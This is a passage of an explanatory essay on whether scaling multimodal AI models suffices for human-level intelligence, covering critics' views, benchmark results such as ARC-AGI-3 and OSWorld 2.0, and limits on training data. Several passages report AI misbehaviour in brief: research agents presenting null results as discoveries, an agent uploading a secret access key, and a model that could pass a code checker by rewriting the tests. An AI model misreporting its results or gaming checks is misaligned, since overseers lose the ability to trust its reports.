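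Marcus wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. If someone asks how much a loan of $10,000 at 5 percent will cost over 12 years, the neural part can turn the question into a formula and an ordinary program can calculate the answer. The program gives the right answer for any numbers, even unusual ones. TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025) lists these hybrids among the most discussed alternatives at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. It also claims everyone there agreed that scaling no longer brings meaningful returns. It names none of them, and the claim is hard to believe because many scaling researchers attend the conference.

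Large models can already write and run programs, which gives them much of what Marcus asked for. He partly agrees. In July 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because they did better when they could run code. Supporters of scaling see the same results as a success for large models, which learned to use a tool that programmers had built decades earlier. Both descriptions fit, but people still dispute whether a model can be reliable if it also chooses when to use the tool, since it may get the arithmetic wrong without ever running the program.

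### Chollet: skill is not intelligence

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because its developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If one player gets good at a new game in ten hours and another needs 10,000 to reach the same level, the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

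He designed a set of puzzles called ARC to measure this. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle uses a new rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much.

In 2025 Chollet co-founded the company Ndea to pursue program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits all the examples. Suppose there are 50 basic operations, such as "rotate" or "fill with blue", and the right program has five steps. There are then 50⁵, or about 312 million, possible programs. If a neural network can narrow each step to the five most promising operations, only 3,125 remain, and the computer can run each one to check whether it reproduces the examples exactly.

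Reasoning models pose a problem for part of Chollet's case, because they now solve many of his puzzles, including kinds he designed after earlier models had failed. When o3 did well at the end of 2024, he said it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models couldn't. His definition still holds, because a model that needs a lot of training and computation to solve a puzzle may still be an inefficient learner. But if models keep getting better at unfamiliar tasks, users may not care how much training the models needed.

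### The critics disagree with one another

| | What is missing | What he would build | His view of large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Prediction of abstract states | World models that plan, such as JEPA | Useful, but not a path to human-level intelligence |
| Sutton | Goals and lifelong learning | Agents that learn from their own experience | Not the right path |
| Sutskever | Human-like generalisation | A new way of learning, not yet published | They will keep improving, but something will be missing |
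| Marcus | Reliable use of rules | Hybrids of networks and symbols | Perhaps one component |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new tasks | Program search guided by networks | A source of intuition for the search |

LeCun and Sutton reject large language models as the foundation of human-level AI. Marcus's and Chollet's approaches could include them as components. Sutskever is hard to place because a new way of learning might still involve training a large network on many kinds of data.

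Their remedies also conflict. LeCun has long compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake that is mostly learning by observation, while Sutton thinks reinforcement learning is nearly all that is needed. Marcus wants engineers to build in symbols and rules, which is close to what Sutton warned against in "The Bitter Lesson". Marcus recalls that LeCun was among those who publicly ridiculed him for writing in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. LeCun now argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but he still wants to replace them with another kind of deep learning.

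The five critics therefore do not all support the same alternative. An investor who gave up on large models would have to choose among approaches whose inventors mostly think the others are wrong. This helps explain why companies keep scaling and add the critics' ideas when those ideas prove useful. The critics' closest point of agreement is that current models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, which Hinton and Amodei also accept.

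### How much the additions have already changed

Some of the objections apply better to the language models of 2023 than to current ones. Reinforcement learning gives a model a goal, such as writing a program that passes its tests, so the model does more than imitate people. This training still falls short of what Sutton wants, because developers choose the goals and the learning mostly ends at release. Tools supply exact calculation and outside checks, which answer part of Marcus's objection and make LeCun's formula less applicable.

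Video generators such as Veo partly work as world models, though LeCun would say that they use most of their resources on details that don't matter. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives his view some theoretical support. In its experiments, predicting summaries of the input, as a JEPA does, was more robust than predicting the input itself when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult. But a company that accepted this result could add a JEPA to a large model instead of replacing the model.

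Researchers have already combined JEPAs with other models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's video encoder to a language model, and the combination set records for models of its size on several tests of answering questions about videos. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes a system that feeds a JEPA's summaries to a model that controls a robot using pictures and instructions. If such combinations work best, LeCun would be right about how to learn from video, and Hinton would still be right to back large multimodal models.

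LeCun's approach also benefits from scale. Assran and colleagues used more video, a larger network, longer training and longer, higher-resolution clips to raise V-JEPA 2's average score on six tests of recognising actions and objects by 4 points, to 88.2 percent. So if the industry turned to JEPA, the data centres that countries are building now would still be useful. But a model like LeWorldModel needs only one chip and a few hours to train. If such small models became competitive at the frontier, a shortage of chips would hold back a country like China much less.

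Neither reinforcement learning nor tools nor video has yet enabled models to learn a job over months from a modest amount of experience. Sutton and Sutskever both regard this ability as central, and it is the most valuable one an alternative approach could demonstrate. A system that started worse than today's models but overtook them after six months in the same office would be much better evidence for a new approach than another result in a simulated maze.

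## What tests of multimodal models show

Most tests of current models last minutes or hours, while learning a job takes months. Each covers a small part of the dispute over whether large multimodal models are the right path, and some hardly involve sight or sound.

### ARC-AGI, from puzzles to games

One of Chollet's ARC puzzles might show three pairs of grids. In each pair, the left-hand grid has several coloured shapes, and the right-hand grid has only the largest of them, turned on its side. The solver gets a fourth left-hand grid and has to draw the matching right-hand grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. They take about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, because its rules have several steps or involve symbols whose meaning the solver has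 to infer.

The best models scored about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 soon after its release. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

A score like that shows that a model can infer hidden rules from a few examples in this format, but not how much practice it needed first, which is what Chollet's definition of intelligence is about. The foundation suspects that companies, intentionally or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, until few test puzzles are really new to it. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the usual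 ARC colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC puzzles before, though not that it had practised on millions of them.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and only later realise that the block has to end up on a marked cell. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter.

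Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and a model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, plus a small bonus if it needs fewer actions than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so any model that finishes a level gets at least 4 percent for it. Later levels count for more, and the first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the game's score. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. It could have got that score by matching people's efficiency on the first level of about one game in 13 and finishing no other levels.

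The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would score well below 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

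Models improved quickly on the private games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Astra scored 99.9 percent the same day with different software around it.

### Whether the model or the software deserves the credit

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model using it can remember things only by writing them in visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets long.

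| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had investigated the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

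Astra's results also suggest that memory was the main difficulty. Under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. Without hidden reasoning, a model may write more of its reasoning in its notes, which the harness keeps.

A harness can also contain human solutions. Researchers at Duke University built one by hand that raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at zero on another. Most of the credit for the 97.1 percent belongs to the researchers. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet sensibly rules out harnesses built for the benchmark and accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the testers report the settings and the cost.

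By that standard, Astra's 99.9 percent is a fair result for a model with a memory system, but it can't fairly be compared with another model's score on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared it with Sol's 7.8 percent. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, is still very large.

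The 62.7 result is the better test of whether scaling alone suffices, because the 99.9 result relied on an added memory system. The 99.9 can still count as evidence for scaling with additions, since the adapter contains no advice about the games. Astra's weights didn't change while it played in either case. It learned each game by keeping a record of what had happened, so neither result resolves Sutton's complaint that models stop learning after training. Most of these games take a person only a few minutes, and a record that works for that long might not work for a job that takes months to learn.

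### What Astra learned, and how far it transfers

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. But it cost much more than paying people to play. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they completed.

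Astra's notes described each game in a private shorthand. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another harness, where Astra could run programs, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. The program was a world model in the sense LeCun cares about, since Astra used it to predict and plan. It was also symbolic, as Marcus would want, although a neural network wrote it.

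These were small worlds with exact rules. ARC Prize itself says that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI. The scores also provide little evidence about vision. According to OpenAI, the harness gives the model each frame as text, with a symbol for every cell, so a model that had never been trained on images could play.

It is also unclear how well the skill carries over to other games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move when a game used common mechanics, but it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar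 way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Anthropic having trained the model on similar games, but his test can't show whether it did.

Astra's progress was uneven too. TNW reports that it scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on an index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis, though the firm released a harder version of the index the next day.

### Using a computer

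Computer work is a better test of multimodal models because an agent has to read screenshots and act on them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It must read the guidelines, find the receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, recover the employee's details from an old report, and notice a new email that changes the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user before submitting.

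Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines the partial score as the average share of marks across all tasks, and the full-completion score as the percentage of tasks with full marks. An employer would care more about full completion. An agent that gets everything right except the amount on the expense claim could score over 90 percent on the partial measure and zero on full completion.

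| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 70.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | 77.9% |

XLANG Lab tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* also lists 13 percent full completion for GPT-5.5. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives Alibaba's figures for its own model, which has more than a trillion weights. The two figures for Opus 5 come from different runs. Snorkel AI measured its full completion, according to Steel, while its partial score comes from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, as do those for Astra and Fable 5.1. That leaderboard ranks models by partial score alone and includes an agent that Yutori sells. Some companies report results for only the 82 tasks that work offline, so small differences between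 models mean little.

Even so, the partial scores rose a lot between June and September. It is harder to tell how much of that rise came from finished work, but Opus 4.8's score can be broken down. Completed tasks contributed 20.6 of its 54.8 points, so it averaged only about 43 percent on the tasks it didn't complete and was usually far from finishing them.

The human comparison here is a time, not a score. Two people completed every task to check that it was possible, but that doesn't show how often an ordinary office worker would get full marks. People would probably miss some checkpoints too.

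The agents failed because they forgot instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work, and seldom because they couldn't click or write code. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site with a secret access key still in it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. This fits LeCun's argument that errors accumulate when a model rarely repairs its mistakes, since recovery and repair made up under 7 percent of the agents' activity. Both models are now several releases old, so newer ones may be able to complete longer tasks.

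Poor visual perception does not seem to have been the main problem either. On tasks that require visual and spatial precision, such as rebuilding an object in design software, GPT-5.5's partial score was 51.2 percent, slightly above its overall average, and Opus 4.7's was 43.9 percent, about five points below its average. The lowest scores were for tasks in which the agent had to infer or keep track of information that wasn't on the screen. GPT-5.5 also bypassed the screen when it could, doing 78 percent of its work through code, files and direct connections to programs. A high score on OSWorld 2.0 would therefore show that a model can do long office tasks, but not that it learned to do them from images.

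### Space, video and robots

Testing Hinton's claim that seeing and handling objects teaches a model about space requires tasks in which text is a poor substitute for that experience. Video games that a model plays from images come closer to this than ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only what was on the screen. People have written a lot about that game, so the model may have known what to do and needed vision mainly to find its way around. *Slay the Spire 2* is a fairer test of learning because it came out after Sol's training data ended. Sol beat one of its randomised daily challenges, though the game has much in common with the original.

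In 2025, Veo 3 succeeded at mazes and V-JEPA 2 at placing cups, tasks that test physical prediction more directly. People can place a cup correctly almost every time, so V-JEPA 2's 80 percent success rate is clearly below theirs. A model could also generate a convincing video of a falling glass without predicting where the pieces land. Researchers could test this by showing the model the start of a real recording, having it predict measurable positions, and comparing its errors with people's.

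Even a perfect score would not show that large multimodal models are the right path, because a JEPA might do as well with far less computation. The robot comparison with Octo favoured LeCun's approach. The most useful evidence for Hinton's side would be that a large model could handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms, and do so better than an otherwise identical model trained on less video.

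### Mathematics without pictures, and research without an answer key

Some of the fastest progress has come in areas where vision matters least, such as mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI whose answers a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems when the level launched in July 2025. OpenAI reports a score of 98 percent for Astra. After Astra solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

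The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) cut the level from 50 problems to 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty questions may therefore have caused some early failures, but they can't explain most of a rise from 5 to 98 percent. Few of these problems need a picture, so the rise is stronger evidence for reinforcement learning and long reasoning than for multimodal training.

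A model's ability to do research is harder to test, because there is no answer key. A company could submit AI-written papers to a conference, but reviewers are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The company could also submit many papers and mention only those that were accepted.

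In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

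Both agents did all the engineering without help and began with ideas close to the authors' own. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the null results as a discovery. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times. No review recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A larger budget would not have helped much, because they finished with time to spare and more than half their model budget unspent.

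The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a small sample. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they were probably not specific to one model or its harness. But Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested Opus 5 or Fable 5, and their experiments came before Astra. The experiments show what models could not do in mid-2026, when similar models were already doing very well in mathematics. One would expect this gap if skill spreads slowly from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't, which is how Amodei says he could be wrong. One round of tests can't show whether the gap is closing.

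### Which predictions failed

Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than people do. Within six months, that expectation proved wrong. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

The general claim that these models have no world model and can't plan is also wrong, because Astra built a world model and planned in games it had never seen. Those games are made of discrete cells, so they don't test LeCun's narrower claim that these models are bad at handling continuous signals such as video and sensor readings.

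Marcus expected longer reasoning to help mainly in mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers easily. The games extend that list, but they fit his explanation because a program can tell when a player has won. His complaint about reliability has held up better, since a model that completes about a third of its office tasks still needs someone to check all of them. The same results show the gap Sutskever described between test scores and usefulness. None of these tests measures whether a model can learn a job over months.

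Chollet may also still be right that enlarging pretrained models would not by itself enable them to solve unfamiliar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the latest language models still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without reasoning first. But this isn't independent support, because Chollet co-founded the foundation that reported it, and it doesn't show what a far larger pretrained model would do.

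Astra's success can't show whether scaling alone would have been enough, because Astra combined scaling with other methods. OpenAI credits the success to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Astra's best score also required the memory system. Even the 96.7 percent it scored with reasoning switched off reflects more than pretraining, since reinforcement learning had already changed the weights. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to test the network as it was before reinforcement learning, and then test another network trained with the whole budget spent on pretraining.

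## Whether training data will run out

Pretraining needs more text as models grow. A developer whose compute grows fourfold can use it most efficiently by roughly doubling both the number of weights in the model and the number of training tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3 percent. If both trends continued, demand for text would double every year, while the supply would take about 23 years to double.

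Hiring people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues calculate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, already holds a similar number of words.

### How Epoch AI estimated the date

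In the 2024 revision of their paper for Epoch AI, Villalobos and his colleagues first estimated how many pages Google has indexed. They searched for 100 words and compared the number of results for each with how often it appears in a large sample of web pages. For example, if a word appears on one page in 1,000 in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

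An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so a page holds about 1,750 tokens and 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion. The paper's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion tokens, and the plausible range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to be worth using. They judged that developers can train on 10 to 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. They then counted the good text more than once, because a model can learn from a second or third reading. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and counting those three times gives about 300 trillion. That falls within the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion that Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give for the effective stock in the summary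 that accompanied the revision, also titled *Will we run out of data?*

They found that training sets for language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010. The largest had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so at that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. A second projection allowed for limits on chips and electricity. It assumed that a company with *C* FLOP of training compute uses √(20*C*/6) tokens, because training takes six operations per weight per token and the company uses 20 tokens per weight. Under that assumption, training on 400 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Combining the two projections gave a median date of 2028 for the data running out, with an 80 percent range of 2026 to 2032.

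Training data will run out sooner if companies overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than is most efficient so that it is cheaper to run. With modest overtraining, the median estimate moved to 2027.

Training on a page doesn't use it up, so a company and its rivals can all train their next models on the same pages. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's authors, compared the use of human writing to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource, according to Fortune (2024). The comparison is misleading in that respect. If text "runs out", companies still have all the text they had before, but they can't keep enlarging their training sets.

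### How the forecast has held up

An earlier version of the forecast was too pessimistic. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than books and scientific papers, which increased the estimated stock of good text fivefold. They also found that models could train on the same text more than once, which increased the effective stock another two to five times. Together these findings raised the estimated supply at least tenfold but delayed the projected date by only a few years, because demand was growing so fast.

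Newspapers sometimes made the problem sound more urgent than the researchers did. In April 2024, newspapers ran headlines saying that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the leader of the study behind those headlines expected companies not to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade. In 2023, Amodei had put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10 percent.

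The largest training set that Villalobos and colleagues listed was the 15 trillion tokens used for Meta's Llama 3. A year later Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, a 2.4-fold increase that matches the trend, although models had written some of that text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their figures. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, which is 1 percent of the level at which text is forecast to run out. The formula above gives about 41 trillion tokens as the efficient amount of text for a run that size.

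Epoch AI is no longer very worried about running out of data. Its *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of publication. Finding enough data may be challenging, according to the report, but synthetic and multimodal data should make it possible.

### Images, audio and video

Adding images, sound and video to the training data would delay a data shortage by less than one might expect. Villalobos and colleagues assume that an image, or a second of video, contains as much useful information as about 30 tokens of text. They therefore estimate that the world's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text, and its video to about 1,350 trillion.

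The paper's video figure looks too low even on its own assumptions. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads would be nearly 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion and then scales up from YouTube to the rest of the web. Correcting this would raise the total for all video to about 4,000 trillion tokens. But if most of what a model can learn from a video is in the speech, each second is worth at most 4 or 5 tokens, and the total falls to about 600 trillion.

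In its study of whether scaling can continue through 2030, Epoch AI thought multimodal data might triple the supply of training data. It estimated that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, a 50-fold range, and The Decoder noted that data was the most uncertain constraint in the study. If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, tripling the supply delays the shortage by only about 15 months.

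These figures also depend on a token of video being able to replace a token of text, which nobody has shown. The closest evidence is Aghajanyan and colleagues' result for speech, but speech is already language. If video teaches a model how objects fall but little about law or chemistry, YouTube would help little when a company runs short of legal and chemical text.

Video for training physical skills is far from running out. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, about as much as YouTube receives in a day and a half. New video is also easy to make. Manufacturers produced about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and a year of continuous recording from all of them would yield over 1,000 times the video now on the web, though most of it would be uneventful.

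### Repeating the same text

Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but each further pass teaches it less. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured this decline in 2023. According to Villalobos and colleagues' summary of the results, a developer with only a quarter as much text can make up for the loss by repeating it or adding computer code. The declining benefit limits how far repetition can help. If each pass taught 90 percent as much as the one before, four passes would be equivalent to one pass over 3.4 times as much text, and unlimited passes to only 10 times as much. Based on Muennighoff and colleagues' estimates, the actual limit is between 3 and 15 times.

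Kim and colleagues found that too much repetition makes a model worse. They trained small models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. After too many passes, the models began to memorise the text and their error on new text rose. Making the models larger didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula doesn't predict this, because they left out most of the runs in which it happened.

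Kim and colleagues reduced the memorising by strengthening weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which probably helps because each model picks up different features of the text. Five models of 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimate that unlimited compute would raise that figure to 5.17.

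These experiments were far smaller than the training of a frontier model. The largest used 1.6 billion tokens, and Llama 3 used more than 9,000 times as many. The method also needs models that are very large for the amount of text. The usual rule of 20 tokens per weight gives 10 million weights for 200 million tokens, but Kim and colleagues used up to 140 times as many weights. At that ratio, 100 trillion tokens of good web text would need a model with 700 trillion weights, and training it on eight passes through the text would take almost 7,000 times as much compute as training Grok 4.

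The method looks much more practical for small, specialised collections. Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, scored 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. The single model used another group's settings, which Kim and colleagues had improved for their own models, so averaging and repetition don't explain the whole difference.

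A company could also keep adding weights to its models after its supply of text stops growing. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that progress would then continue, but slow down, for three to six years before levelling off. By then, more text might not help much. In the corrected scaling formula, limited data adds about 0.08 to Chinchilla's error but would add only about 0.01 with 300 trillion tokens. But the formula comes from far smaller models, and even a tiny reduction in error may matter for difficult work.

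### Training on text that models write

In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day. At that rate, they would produce nearly as many words in a year as there are high-quality words in Common Crawl. It is less clear what a model can learn from such text.

In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that the output became more and more uniform and unrealistic. Researchers call this model collapse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose "heron" makes up one in every 1,000 words of the real text, and a model generates 1,000 words to train the next model. The chance that "heron" never appears is about 37 percent, and a model trained without the word can't produce it for later models. A larger sample makes the loss less likely in any one generation, but the word could still be lost in a later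 one.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues answered in 2024 that models collapse because each generation discards the real text. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. In the simplest case they analysed, each generation adds the same amount of error if the old data are discarded, so ten generations produce ten times the error of one. If the data accumulate, each generation adds less error than the last (1, then 1/4, then 1/9, and so on), and the total never exceeds about 1.65 times the error from the first generation.

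No sensible company would throw away its real text, so model collapse is a weaker objection than it first seemed. It could still be a problem if new web pages fill up with unlabelled model output, because a company then can't tell which of its data is real.

Kim and colleagues showed that synthetic text can improve a model. They had a model with 300 million weights write text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the real 200 million tokens. The new model's error was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the real text alone. The researchers suggest that the process works like averaging two models. The synthetic text can't have contained any facts that were missing from the original, so it helps a model learn more from what people have written but would not add a discovery that nobody has written down.

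Synthetic data can add new knowledge if something independent checks it. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve olympiad geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. A program can check whether a geometry proof is valid, so the checked data can be better than the usual output of the model that produced them, but no such program exists for essays or business plans.

### Practice on tasks that a program can check

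Reinforcement learning depends on the same kind of checking and needs tasks instead of text. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 models on one pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI's models improved for 18 months through post-training alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Both accounts come from outside OpenAI, but together they are the best evidence that progress can continue for a while without more text.

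Good tasks are scarce. If a model solves a problem in all of its 16 attempts, or in none, training has no better attempts to reinforce. The useful problems are the ones it sometimes solves, so a company needs harder ones as the model improves. Each task also needs a checker that is hard to fool. A program that marks code by running its tests will give full marks to a model that rewrites the tests. Most work has no checker at all, and SemiAnalysis noted in 2025 that o1 had improved most in areas where answers can be verified.

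Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI could take over most jobs without companies having to record millions of attempts at each one, which might take decades. It argues that AI systems could first become very good at AI research, which happens inside a data centre, and then invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. This method would also work outside the data centre, according to the paper, because good learning methods tend to be general. For example, the program that mastered chess also mastered Go, and the transformer was designed for text but handles images and sound.

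This reply assumes that AI systems will find the method that Sutton and Sutskever say is missing. Chess and Go also have exact rules, so they are weak evidence about nursing or sales. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that such problems will significantly slow the scenarios in which AI becomes superhuman in under a year. Forethought also expects data to slow progress, so the two articles disagree less than their titles suggest.

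### What the shift away from pretraining does to the forecast

According to SemiAnalysis estimates reported by Qian, pretraining took up 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to take up 7 percent by late 2026. Post-training's share is projected to rise from about 5 percent to 55 percent over the same period. Other uses account for the rest.

The amount of pretraining may not have fallen, even though its share of compute has. That share fell by a factor of 9.6, so companies now do more pretraining if their total compute grew by more than that. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its compute also tripled the year before, it grew ninefold over the two years, and the amount of pretraining hardly changed.

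Even so, the shift undermines the original argument, which assumed that training sets would keep growing as fast as they had in the past. If pretraining compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, the efficient amount of text grows 1.4-fold a year. A company that started with 36 trillion tokens in 2025 would then not need 300 trillion until about 2031. If training sets kept growing at their past rate, it would need them in 2027. If pretraining compute stopped growing, the company would never need that many.

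It is hard to know why companies moved to reinforcement learning. They may have done so because it offered more improvement for the money, or partly because good new text was already getting scarce. SemiAnalysis also raises the possibility that OpenAI had technical problems with pretraining, and says OpenAI has now fixed them. If pretraining resumes its rapid growth, the old deadline will matter again.

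### Which data are scarce now

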